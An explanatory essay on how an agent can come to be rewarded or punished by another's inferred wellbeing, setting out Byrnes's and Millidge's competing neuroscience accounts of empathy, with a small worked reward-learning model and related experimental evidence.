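# How an agent can be rewarded by others' wellbeing that it only infers

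## Why another's wellbeing is hard to build into a reward

People often act as though others' pain and pleasure were punishing or rewarding to themselves, although nobody perceives another's feelings directly. Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to explain how feelings that an individual can only infer come to motivate it. For example, a man may feel bad when a friend calls to say she is ill, even though her voice sounds much as usual and he knows of her illness only from her words.

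Describing the call precisely requires a few terms from the study of learning. A *reward* is a signal that trains an agent's behaviour by making whatever led up to it more likely in future, or less likely if the signal is negative. When someone eats sugar, the reward in this sense is the signal set off in the brain, not the sugar itself. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the signal. Evolution built one into the listener, and a programmer builds one into an artificial agent. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) counts dozens of entries in the human reward function, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. The listener also has a *learned world model*, the picture of the world he has acquired from experience, which includes guesses about things he cannot sense. His friend's illness is a *hidden state* in this model, a feature of the world that he can only infer.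 He also has a *learned reward model*, which is trained on past rewards and predicts how much reward a situation will bring.

The learned reward model easily accounts for some of his bad feeling, since dinners with her have been pleasant and the one they planned for Friday will not happen. But he would feel bad about her illness even if they had planned no dinner. The puzzle is that the hidden state itself, her being unwell, seems to work as a punishment for him.

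### The reward function comes before the concepts

Evolution fixed the listener's reward function before he was born, and he learned his concepts of this friend, of illness and of telephones later. Let *x* be his sensory input so far and *z* = *f*(*x*; *θ*) the current state of his world model, where *θ* stands for everything that learning has set, such as the strengths of his synapses. A reward function can take *x* as its input, because eyes, ears and skin connect to the brain in much the same way in everyone. But caring about the friend seems to require a function of *z* that picks out his estimate of how she is. The right function depends on *θ*, which does not exist yet when the reward function takes shape. A designer who writes a reward function for an untrained network has the same problem.

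Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how abstract symbols connect to the things they refer to. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes 2022) rests on two main premises. The first is that social drives, such as the wish to be liked, come from genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second is that the learned parts of the brain, more than 90% of it according to his *Two subsystems*, start out empty and fill up within a lifetime. The concepts in them therefore form what the 2026 version of his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls "a large unlabeled data structure". Yet social drives respond to those concepts. In Byrnes's example, an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid.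 Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents this, and that pattern has to set off the right innate circuit.

Byrnes rejects two quick explanations of how the relevant neurons become connected to the circuit. The genome cannot wire them to it directly, because nothing in the genome could indicate which neurons will come to represent Rita's remark. Saying that the brain learns the connection is incomplete, because learning needs a corrective signal and the explanation must identify where that signal comes from.

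People get jittery when told that a spider is behind them. The original 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains this with a crude spider detector in the brainstem. Whenever the detector fires, it corrects a predictor that takes learned concepts as its input, until the word "spider" is enough to trigger the reaction. This kind of explanation works well for many things, but no signal from the listener's own senses reliably marks when the friend is really unwell, so it is unclear what could correct the predictor in her case.

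Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from similar premises in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner imagines someone who wants an AI to value trees and plans to give it a utility function that counts the trees in its world model. Before training, nobody knows which circuits will encode "tree" or how, so nobody can write that function in advance. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle with the concept of death, or of one's family. A hardwired detector needs its input at a predictable neural location. The cells that carry signals out of the retina have one, so a built-in detector for cute faces is quite possible, but learned concepts probably lack one. Turner infers that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, and that most human values arise from what this machinery learns.

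A circuit could find the concept "person" in any brain if concepts settled in roughly the same relative place in everyone, which might happen if all brains learn edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner objects that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas. A circuit that looked where sighted people typically represent "person" would miss the concept in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to provide. Turner does not rule out that evolution could have found some other method. He first put the chance of that below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%. These are one person's estimates, based on a plausibility argument rather than an experiment.

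Commenters on Turner's essay objected that evolution had produced working control systems for hunger, danger and mating long before the cortex existed, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily states those systems regulate. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers a bodily fear response, so the older circuitry has some access to learned beliefs. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this more, but wanted evidence that such access extends to abstract concepts. The objection seems right about fear, where the belief concerns something that may happen to the believer's own body. It helps much less with the phone call, because the friend's illness changes nothing in the listener's body unless her states are already linked to his, and that link is what needs explaining.

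How much of the brain learns from scratch remains an open question. Byrnes concedes that one could escape the problem by rejecting the premise that much of it does, and an essay in Asterisk that is sympathetic to his theory calls it "far from validated in its details". A reply to *The heritability of human values* (2022), which critiques Turner's position from behaviour genetics, compares the roughly 25,000 human genes with something like 100 trillion synapses. The argument here needs only a weaker premise. Even if the genome supplies a rough concept of "person" or "pain", it is doubtful that it supplies a concept of this friend, her diagnosis, or the English sentence in which she reports it.

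### Rewarding a cue instead

The simplest way around the problem is to attach the reward to something the agent can sense directly. Filial imprinting, in which young birds become attached to a parent soon after hatching, shows how well this can work. A duckling needs to stay near its mother, but its genome does not specify her individual appearance. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik, 2019) explains that the duckling becomes attached to any moving stimulus of suitable size that it sees during a sensitive period. In nature that is nearly always the mother, but in a laboratory it can be something else. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that 15 minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box gives a domestic chick a preference for the box that lasts at least two days. Chicks also have an untrained attraction to the head and neck of a hen,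 but it is loose enough that they will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* describes how conservationists made use of this looseness with young whooping cranes, which imprinted on people in costumes and then followed them on their first migration as they flew an ultralight aircraft.

Byrnes sketches how this might work in a gosling, though he warns that he does not know the imprinting literature well. A simple image processor in the midbrain detects something roughly mother-like. During the critical period, each detection sends a teaching signal to a predictor, which adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the corrections stop and the predictor keeps its settings. The genome fixes the location of the predictor's output line, so innate circuitry can use the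 learned response to one particular goose's appearance to reward the gosling for staying close to her.

McCabe's review gives some support to the division into a detector and a learner. In chicks, a neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves the attraction to heads and necks intact, so the two rely on different mechanisms. The idea that the settings freeze fits the evidence less well, at least in chicks, because those that met a new object the day after training lost part of their preference for the first one. The role of reward is Byrnes's conjecture. *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* (Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik, 2021) describes imprinting as a process that "lacks explicit reinforcement". What a duckling learns can be much subtler than the cue that started the learning. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects of the same shape and afterwards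 preferred new pairs whose shapes also matched.

Evolution could have handled others' wellbeing in this way, with built-in detectors for cries and grimaces that trigger a negative reward. Such detectors make mistakes in both directions. Byrnes's spider detector would fire at a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still, and a cry detector would fire at an actor and miss a friend who hides her distress. It would also miss anyone suffering in another room, and the friend on the phone who keeps her voice level. *The Transdiagnostic Relevance of Self-Other Distinction to Psychiatry* makes a related distinction in human psychology: people tend to mirror states that they can see, but have to reason about the other's mind when the visible signs are misleading or absent, as with deception or verbal reports. An agent rewarded for the absence of crying would also get the same reward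 for closing the door as for comforting the child.

Learning could go some way towards covering cases like the phone call. A predictor trained on cries might come to respond to the word "hospital", because crying often follows it. But it would still be predicting crying, so if a stoical friend never cried, it would gradually learn to treat her illnesses as unimportant.

### Contagion, empathy, sympathy, harm aversion and mentalizing

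Observers often can't easily tell whether someone is responding to a cue or to another person's state, and the everyday word "empathy" makes this harder because it covers several different things. *Emotional contagion* means coming to share another's emotional state, with or without knowing that it comes from them. *What is Sympathy?* (2022) gives the example of becoming cheerful on arriving at a party where people are enjoying themselves. *Empathy* means sharing another's feeling while knowing that it is theirs. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) uses a definition in which the empathizer has a feeling that resembles the other's, has it because they observed or imagined the other's feeling, and knows this. *Sympathy*, or empathic concern, means caring how another fares, whether or not one shares the feeling. *The empathic brain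 and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (Decety and Moriguchi, 2007) notes that sympathy often follows from empathy but may also come from imagining the other's perspective. *Harm aversion* means avoiding actions because they hurt another, even at a cost to oneself. *Mentalizing* means working out what another thinks or feels, which need not involve caring.

Four cases show the differences between contagion, mentalizing, empathy, sympathy and harm aversion. A newborn who starts crying because the baby in the next cot is crying shows contagion and, as far as anyone can tell, none of the others. A torturer who works out what his victim fears most is mentalizing, and may do it very well while feeling nothing and not caring about the victim. A chess player who winces when a rival shuts a hand in a car door, but is still glad to win by default, has empathy without sympathy. He also lacks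 harm aversion if he would have been willing to slam the door himself. Someone who reads about an earthquake and wants the survivors to be all right has sympathy, but harm aversion does not apply because nothing he is about to do would hurt them.

Singer reports that in psychopathy, mentalizing (the ability to infer others' mental states) is intact, but the tendency to empathize is reduced. In autism, mentalizing is impaired, but researchers find no deficit in empathy once they control for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Among people in general, skill at mentalizing does not significantly correlate with skill at empathizing. An agent could therefore have an excellent model of human feelings without being rewarded by people's wellbeing.

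Newborns are a more doubtful case. In Simner's classic study, three-day-old babies cried more at the cry of another baby their age than at white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. But a cry is also an unpleasant noise, so contagious crying could be a response to that cue, with no sharing of another's state. Ruffman and colleagues (2019), in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, raised this objection and found that two-year-olds reacted about equally to crying and to white noise with matching acoustic properties. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tested the objection on 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the UK. They played recordings of crying, laughing and babbling, along with sirens edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does, and measured the temperature of the infants'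 noses, which shifts with emotional arousal. Crying changed the temperature more than the sirens did and produced stronger behavioural reactions. This is decent evidence against the unpleasant-noise explanation at ten months, but it doesn't settle what happens at three days. The temperature measure also counted changes in either direction, so it shows that the infants were aroused but not that they felt what the crying infant felt.

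### Three questions for the evidence

The agent might infer another's state by reacting to a sound or a face, or by drawing on its whole world model, as it must for the phone call. Two proposals differ on where this ability comes from. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, treats empathy as a by-product of learning to predict one's own rewards, while Byrnes posits a dedicated innate circuit that reads learned concepts.

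An agent that infers another's wellbeing also needs a way to turn that inference into reward, which could be positive, negative or zero. A person who correctly recognizes someone's misery may feel distressed, indifferent or pleased. Byrnes points out that people feeling schadenfreude are happy because someone else is unhappy, and that an angry person can get angrier when the other person is calm. Evidence that a brain or a network represents another's pain therefore doesn't show whether the agent will try to relieve it.

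Later learning could undo the link. Suppose the listener has learned to cringe when something is about to hit him in the stomach, and he also cringes weakly when he sees another man being punched. Each time, he braces and no blow lands on him. An ordinary learning process would correct the cringe as a false prediction, and after enough such scenes he should watch unmoved. Byrnes raises this difficulty for his own account, and it applies to any account in which feeling for others starts as an overextended prediction about oneself. A separate problem is that the listener could learn to avoid thinking about a sick friend if doing so is unpleasant. In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes replies that accurate prediction, not reward, shapes what people believe, so the listener cannot simply unlearn that she is ill. He can still call her less often, and Byrnes accepts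 that this sort of avoidance happens, citing people who burn out and quit jobs working with the traumatized.

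## Empathy as a by-product of learning one's own rewards

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), an essay he labels "pretty speculative", Beren Millidge thinks that the basic capacity to respond to others' feelings as if they were one's own is a by-product of how mammals learn about rewards, and that evolution strengthened or restricted it afterwards. Evolutionary accounts usually start instead from the benefits of empathy. Animals that help others tend to receive help in return, which could have led natural selection to build a special mechanism for caring. If he is right, the phone call is much less puzzling, because the listener's experience of his own illnesses had already made the concept of his friend's illness unpleasant. The genome did not need to specify where in his brain that concept would be.

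### How a selfish reward model spills over

The brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, perhaps a single number at any moment, but the state of its world model (*z* in the notation above) can vary in an enormous number of ways. An animal experiences the rewards of only a tiny fraction of these states. To plan, it must also judge states it has only imagined, such as being on the far side of a river, so it needs a learned reward model to estimate their rewards. An agent that could look up the true reward of every imaginable state would not need this model. Millidge gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a rational agent, which would understand people's minds very well but feel nothing for them.

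A world model that compresses experience efficiently will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because much of what it knows about pain applies to both. Millidge thinks that keeping separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice as much storage and data. He expects the same efficient compression to produce neurons that respond to an action regardless of who performs it.

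Suppose the reward model generalizes smoothly, so that similar states get similar estimates. A man who has burned his hand has learned to expect a large negative reward from the state "my hand is burning". When he sees a friend burn hers, his world model enters a similar state, and his reward model gives that state some negative value too. This can happen even if his reward function is entirely selfish, because the error is in the reward model's estimate. Since the brain chooses plans by their estimated reward, a plan that gets her hand under cold water will look attractive to him.

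Millidge thinks that another learned predictor, centred on the amygdala, overgeneralizes in the same way. It anticipates bodily reactions such as pain and flinching, and when someone else's injury triggers it, the observer winces. Any good enough world model would learn to mentalize without either overgeneralization, because people's thoughts help to predict what they do. Millidge's proposal resembles the older perception-action model of empathy, in which perceiving another's state activates one's own representation of that state, but adds that this needn't have evolved specially.

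### What the account predicts

If reward generalizes between similar representations, people should empathize more with others the more closely those others resemble them. Millidge points to evidence that people empathize more with members of their own group, and that their empathy for other species falls with evolutionary distance from humans. An evolved mechanism for helping kin and allies could produce much the same pattern, so these findings are weak evidence for his account over this alternative. He also suggests that larger, more capable models may have broader empathy, but adds that they may draw finer distinctions, which would narrow it. Until someone works out which effect is stronger, it is unclear what evidence would count against that prediction.

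Mammals and birds combine built-in rewards with a general-purpose learner, so Millidge expects some empathy in essentially all of them. He cites rats that become more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks, and elephants and dolphins that look after injured companions. One commenter doubts that the pattern is so general, because territorial mammals presumably learn in the same way but show no general empathy.

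People often fail to empathize with their enemies. Millidge thinks the cortex learns to suppress this empathy, since the genome cannot specify in advance who the enemy will be. He relies on a study of Jewish-Israeli and Arab-Palestinian adolescents, *Adolescents growing up amidst intractable conflict attenuate brain response to pain*, which recorded brain activity magnetically. The cortical region that registers touch responded automatically to everyone's pain, and a later enhancement followed only for pain in the adolescents' own group. Millidge interprets this as empathy for everyone, which the cortex then inhibits towards the outgroup. But an extra response to one's own group would produce the same pattern without any inhibition.

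If empathy is a by-product of the reward model, people who lack it, such as psychopaths, should have a faulty reward model. Millidge notes that psychopaths tend to have other deficits, including blunted emotion and poor learning from punishment. Someone who learned normally about their own pains and pleasures but felt nothing for anyone else's would be a serious problem for Millidge's account.

### Tofu and feta

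Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that ordinary learning would remove the spillover almost at once. For example, a child who loves tofu may be drawn to feta at first sight because the two look alike, but one bite teaches the child the difference, and no adult likes feta because it resembles tofu. Byrnes argues that "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are also very different situations. Only the first requires the agent to chew and leaves it with a full stomach, so a world model must distinguish them to predict well. A reward model trained on the results will then learn to assign a high value to the agent's own meal and none to Ahmed's.

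He allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the predicted pleasure of a hug never follows, so learning should correct the prediction, as with the cringe at seeing another man punched. He doubts the effect would last five minutes.

A commenter objected that analogies do transfer feelings, and said that someone who enjoys imagining picking up tofu with a fork would enjoy imagining the same with feta. Byrnes agreed that this works if the person enjoys the fork sliding in, because a fork slides into feta too. If the person wants the tofu for its taste, the resemblance gives him no reason to want feta. Similarly, a punch is bad for the person who takes it because it hurts. A sociopath who saw Ahmed take one might briefly think of his own pain, realize that he has nothing to worry about, and carry on. Byrnes adds that people submit to torture out of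 empathy, and he thinks a stray association is far too weak to motivate that.

### The dispute in numbers

A small reward model with two features makes the disagreement precise. *Pain present* applies whenever someone is in pain, and *pain is mine* applies when that someone is the agent. The predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features that apply, and both weights start at zero. The model learns by what psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After each event, the weight of every feature that applied changes by the prediction error (actual reward minus predicted reward) times the learning rate, here 0.1.

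If the agent's own pain carries a reward of −10, then at the first injury the prediction is 0 and the error is −10, so each weight moves to −1. At the next injury the prediction is −2 and the error is −8, so each weight moves to −1.8. With more injuries, each weight approaches −5, and together they correctly predict −10. The weights share the total equally because the two features have always occurred together, so nothing in the agent's experience shows which one matters. When the agent first sees another individual in pain, only *pain present* applies, so the prediction is −5. This is Millidge's spillover, and it occurs even though the agent has only ever been punished for its own pain.

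The next update depends on the reward that actually arrives. If it is 0, the error is +5 and the weight of *pain present* moves to −4.5. Each further sight of pain shrinks the prediction by a tenth, so after *n* sights it is −5 × 0.9ⁿ, or about −0.6 after 20. Byrnes's objection is that the prediction fades in this way. If something in the brain instead delivers a real punishment of −5 whenever the agent sees another in pain, the error is zero and the weight stays at −5. With a real punishment of −3, the prediction settles at −3. Reward or punishment triggered by what happens to someone else is called *vicarious reward*.

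The speed of the decline depends on the learning rate. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. His explanation is that a needless cringe does little harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing every time, so the brain should learn only weakly from false alarms. With a learning rate of 0.005, the prediction would still be −4.5 after 20 sights and would take about 420 to reach −0.6. Byrnes thinks judgements of good and bad are much harder to fool. His rough guess is that the brain devotes 10,000 times as many neurons to them as to deciding when to cringe.

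| Predicted reward after this many sights of another's pain | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No actual punishment | −5.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| No actual punishment, learning rate 0.005 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −4.9 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| Actual punishment of −3 | −5.0 | −4.8 | −4.2 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Actual punishment of −5 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The agent's own injuries can interrupt the decline. After 20 sights of another's pain without punishment, the model predicts only −5.6 for the agent's own pain. The next injury pushes both weights down, which moves the prediction for another's pain from −0.6 back to about −1. This recovery is temporary, because if injuries and sights keep alternating, *pain present* ends at 0 and *pain is mine* at −10, which predicts both kinds of event exactly.

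### Whether the spillover could survive

Millidge argues for shared representations because they are economical, and a learner with limited capacity might be unable to separate itself from others completely. However, the two-feature model makes this separation with one extra feature and no second copy of the concept of pain. An agent needs that feature anyway, to know whether to pull its own hand out of the fire. Without it, if one in ten of the pains the agent encounters is its own, the predicted reward settles around −1 for every pain, and the agent hardly avoids injury.

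A milder limit on capacity can preserve some spillover, but it also makes the model misjudge the agent's own rewards. Suppose that the agent's own pain and others' pain are equally common, and that learning penalizes large weights by adding 0.1 times the sum of their squares to the average squared error. The weight shared by both kinds of pain then settles at about −1.2, and the weight specific to the agent's own pain at about −7.3. Another's pain permanently keeps a value of about −1.2, but the model values the agent's own pain at about −8.5.

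Top-down modulation could explain why the response is weaker towards enemies, but not why it persists towards friends. Whatever adjusts the reward model's estimates must also learn from something, and if no punishment ever follows a friend's pain, it should learn to cancel the estimate for friends as well as for enemies. Millidge also points out that mass murder has typically required a long period of dehumanization beforehand, which suggests that people have some feeling for strangers that propaganda must overcome. Byrnes would accept that people have this feeling and denies only that spillover could sustain it.

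Millidge's remaining answer is that evolution shaped a capacity that first arose as a by-product of learning. Byrnes had already raised the prediction-error objection in the discussion of Millidge's essay, and Millidge conceded much of it. He thought that people lose much of their empathy with age and experience, and agreed with another commenter that the effect would probably "wash out with strong optimization". Where the effect persists, he suggested, the brain uses the spillover as a signal, detects whether the other is a friend or an enemy, and returns real reward or punishment accordingly. This could produce shared happiness for a friend and schadenfreude for an enemy.

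In the example, that amounts to adding a real punishment, and it leaves little disagreement between Millidge and Byrnes. Byrnes agrees that thinking about one's own happiness and thinking about Ahmed's will always use some of the same neurons, and he finds it plausible that evolved mechanisms exploit the overlap. The innate circuit he proposes would supply the reward. He explains in *Social drives 1* why it matters where the generalization happens. Later rewards correct it if it happens downstream of the reward signal, in the estimates. If it happens upstream, it changes whether the reward signal fires, so the estimates are right and learning doesn't change them. All that remains of the by-product account is the claim that evolution did not have to create the link between one's own pain and another's from nothing, although it did have to make the link last.

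A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a source of real reward that might need no special circuit. In a very social species, others' wellbeing may predict one's own, because helping them makes help in return more likely. If another's pain lowers the agent's own reward by 1 unit on average, the agent learns to predict −1. Byrnes replied that such motives disappear when the incentive does. As a child, he didn't drive because it was illegal and dangerous, but once he was old enough he started without a second thought. Someone who is kind only to get help in return would turn on his friends just as easily once he stood to gain from it.

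### Telling the two accounts apart

If empathy is a by-product of learning from one's own rewards, repeatedly seeing pain without feeling any should weaken it, so habituation seems an obvious test. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015) analysed brain scans of 62 students who spent about 45 minutes looking at photographs of hands, half of them with a device pressing painfully on a finger. The extra response to the painful pictures fell in parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex, which are also active during one's own pain. The students' ratings of how much pain the other person felt stayed about the same, so they still recognized the pain while part of their reaction to it faded.

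This decline is probably not the unlearning that Byrnes describes. The students were 23 on average and had presumably seen other people in pain many times, so on his account any spillover should have disappeared in early childhood. Responses to many kinds of repeated stimuli fade, and comparing painful with neutral pictures removes only the fading common to both. The parts of the insula and cingulate where the response faded were also farther back in the brain than the core areas that a meta-analysis had linked to empathy for pain. The core areas showed no detectable fading, which fits a real vicarious punishment better than an uncorrected mistake, but a brain scan can't show that a response is a punishment.

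Half of these students had first felt the device press painfully on their own finger, and the others had felt only a light touch. In the two-feature model, a fresh injury partly restores the response to others' pain. But Preis and colleagues had previously found weaker responses in the core areas among the students who had felt the pain, and the new analysis found no difference in how fast responses there faded. The weaker responses could still fit the model if the device hurt less than the students had feared, because an estimate shared between self and others would then drop for both. The students who had felt the pain rated it at only 3.5 out of 10 on average.

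*Walking a fine line* describes a study in which Danziger and colleagues scanned people with congenital insensitivity to pain and found that their insula and cingulate cortex still responded to the pain of others. This counts against the simplest version of Millidge's account, in which the response to one's own pain generalizes to the pain of others, because these people have never felt pain. The finding isn't decisive, since they presumably know fear and grief and could generalize from those. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises two further possibilities. The patients may have responded by reasoning about the other person's perspective, since they also used additional prefrontal regions, and the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important rather than to pain specifically.

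Shared pleasure could help to show whether people stop reacting to others' feelings because they unlearn the reaction or because they avoid paying attention. Byrnes suspects that someone who saw punches every day would stop cringing mainly because he had learned to direct his attention elsewhere. Millidge answered that people also become desensitized to strongly positive experiences, which they would have every reason to seek out. If shared joy fades as fast as shared pain when neither has consequences for the observer, avoidance cannot be the main explanation. In a University of Southern California study, people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped. In the two-feature model, such a feeling should start to fade at the first unrewarded smile. Its persistence suggests that unlearning is slow or that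 something else was rewarding, though the experiment doesn't show that the feeling would last a lifetime.

Other people's reactions can also change how much empathy someone feels. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) showed women videos of people receiving painful shocks, together with another viewer's rating of how bad the sight felt. The women's own reports of feeling bad rose if they saw strong reactions and fell if they saw weak ones. These changes followed the accumulated errors in their predictions of the other viewer's ratings, and carried over to victims they had not seen before. In the group that saw strong reactions, the time the women were willing to spend helping a victim rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. Both groups repeatedly watched others in pain without being hurt themselves, but feeling declined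 only in the group that saw weak reactions. Social learning can evidently outweigh any erosion of empathy from repetition, at least in self-reports over the course of an experiment.

All these participants had human brains, with whatever social circuits evolution put there, so none of the results isolates the effect of spillover. An experiment on an artificial agent with a known, purely selfish reward function could isolate it. Millidge proposes measuring an AI's empathy by presenting it with test scenes during training. If Byrnes is right, any value the selfish agent gives to others' states should appear early and shrink as the agent learns which events bring it reward. If that value stayed high in a capable agent after long training, even though nothing that happened to others ever affected its reward, Byrnes's objection would fail.

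## A built-in circuit that reads learned concepts

If the spillover from one's own rewards fades, something else has to punish the listener whenever his friend is ill, and keep doing so for life. Byrnes thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem does this. He first described it in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and rewrote the central parts in May 2026. The circuit needs input on whether the listener is thinking about another person and how that person seems to feel. Both exist only as learned concepts, so most of the proposal is about how innate circuitry could get access to them. The proposal combines innate detectors, predictors, control over attention and learning, and a brief reading of the listener's feeling-concepts while he attends to someone else.

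### Detecting another person

Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have simple innate detectors for conspecifics (members of their own species), because nearly all have innate behaviors towards them, such as mating, fighting and huddling. In people, the detectors would respond to things like faces, voices, a human gait and eye contact. Any of these detectors sets off the same brief response, which Byrnes originally called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In 2026 he renamed it the *social attention reflex*, because he now thinks of it as a fast, involuntary reaction, like a startle, that shifts attention.

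The evidence for a face detector comes mainly from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) found 216 neurons there that responded to images, and they responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded 222 such neurons in two macaques. Within 60 milliseconds of an image appearing, about half of the neurons distinguished between kinds of object, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. Face areas in the cortex take longer, 80 to 100 milliseconds.

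However, when Yu and colleagues silenced the relay that carries signals from the retina to the visual cortex, the neurons almost stopped responding to images. So the signal seems to pass through the cortex, which Byrnes thinks learns from scratch. This may not matter much, because evolution could perhaps rely on simple filters, like those in the first visual area of the cortex, forming in the same place in everyone. In a computer model, such filters were enough to tell faces from other objects about 80% of the time. But the monkeys were adults, so the recordings can't show that the neurons' preference is innate.

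### Training a predictor on one's own feelings

Byrnes's predictors learn to link concepts to innate reactions, like the one that makes people jittery at the word "spider". A predictor's output can also trigger the reaction it predicts, which he calls "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". Just thinking of an absent friend can therefore trigger the social attention reflex. He guesses that most of these predictors are in the amygdala and a few nearby regions.

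Innate circuits have signals for the listener's own pain, pleasure and arousal, but none for his friend's feelings that could train a predictor. Byrnes therefore wants a predictor that learns from the listener's own feelings and then responds to his thoughts about his friend's. The difficulty is stopping it from unlearning the connection each time he thinks about her pain while feeling fine himself.

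Byrnes's solution depends on attention. When someone looks closely at a swamp, the visual concepts active in his cortex have to fit what his eyes receive, but when he daydreams, he can picture a singer's new dress instead. Byrnes thinks the same is true of *interoception*, the sensing of one's own bodily condition, in which he includes pain. While the listener attends to how he feels, his concept of pain is active only if he is in pain, but other thoughts can activate it when he attends to something else.

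The predictor therefore learns only while attention is on the listener's own body. Over many such moments, it learns which concepts go with actual pain or pleasure, so Byrnes calls it an *interoceptive concept finder*. He compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train on a network's internal activity to find where the network represents something. To show why learning has to stop at other times, he imagines someone reading a novel whose hero is in a rage. The reader's concept of intense rage is active, but the reader is mildly angry at most, and learning from that mismatch would corrupt the predictor. In the two-feature model of pain, this means the learning rate is zero whenever the pain is someone else's, so the response to that pain stays at −5.

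Other predictors can learn about the same feeling from different inputs. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a tyrannical boss called Zoe. A predictor that uses sight and hearing learns that Zoe's arrival means stress for her employee. The interoceptive concept finder does not respond to that pattern, but it does respond if Zoe herself seems stressed. The employee can therefore be tense about meeting her and still register that she is in a good mood.

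### Reading the feeling

When the listener notices his friend, the social attention reflex briefly pulls his attention away from his own bodily feelings. His concepts of feelings can then shift to fit the rest of his thoughts, which are about her. If she winces, the sight weakly activates his concept of pain, because he has learned that wincing goes with pain, and this activates the predictor. A gate passes the predictor's output to the reward circuitry only during the fraction of a second that the reflex is active, when the output carries information about her.

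This step takes only a learned association between the friend and a feeling, so he doesn't need to imagine himself in her place or feel hurt himself. Byrnes says that even his own name for the step, "transient empathetic simulation", may be an overstatement.

Byrnes draws the rest of the circuit as diagrams. In simplified form, it comes to this:

```
flag    = 1 if the social attention reflex is active, otherwise 0
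feeling = output of the feeling-predictor: pleasure (+) or displeasure (−)
side    = +1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy
arousal = how much seems to be at stake with this person (0 or more)

reward  = flag × feeling × side × arousal
```

Suppose a woman's friend comes in wincing and clutching her wrist. The sight of a person sets the flag to 1. The wince activates the woman's concept of pain, and the predictor outputs a feeling of, say, −6. The side is +1, and with an arousal of 0.5 the reward is 1 × −6 × 1 × 0.5 = −3. This is a real punishment, so her learned reward model settles at −3 for this friend's pain, as in the third row of the table in the previous section. Plans that would end the pain, such as fetching ice, now look attractive to her.

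If a rival comes in with the same injury, the flag, the feeling and the arousal are the same, but the side is −1 and the reward is +3. She reads his pain just as accurately, but it pleases her. Plans that would hurt him more also gain value, which is why Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit".

Arousal adjusts the size of the reward. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but more seems to be at stake with the boss, so he reacts more strongly to how the boss seems to feel. For a stranger who evokes an arousal of only 0.1, the same wince would give −0.6. The formula leaves out some of what Byrnes proposes. He treats friend and enemy as a matter of degree, and he thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. He also leaves it mostly to other circuits to set the friend-or-enemy value, suggesting only that people who bring good things, such as food when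 one is hungry, probably move towards "friend" over time.

### Why the generalization must come before the reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why it isn't enough for the learned reward model to generalize. When a man sees a big spider, an innate detector responds to it and the reward function delivers a punishment. If he then closes his eyes, the spider is just as dangerous, but no innate detector can respond to a spider he only knows is there.

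If generalization happens only after the reward signal, the learned reward model at first predicts punishment for "unseen spider nearby" because that resembles "spider in view". But the punishment stops when he closes his eyes, so the model updates, and he learns that closing his eyes solves the problem. If generalization also happens before the reward signal, the thought of the unseen spider activates a predictor that triggers a real punishment. The reward model's prediction is then accurate, and he keeps wanting to get away from the spider.

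Similarly, if a predictor couldn't trigger the social attention reflex, someone visiting a friend in hospital would soon learn that her illness is bad only while he is looking at her. Because a predictor can trigger it, thinking of her at home can be punishing too. This is how the circuit avoids the prediction-error objection to Millidge's account.

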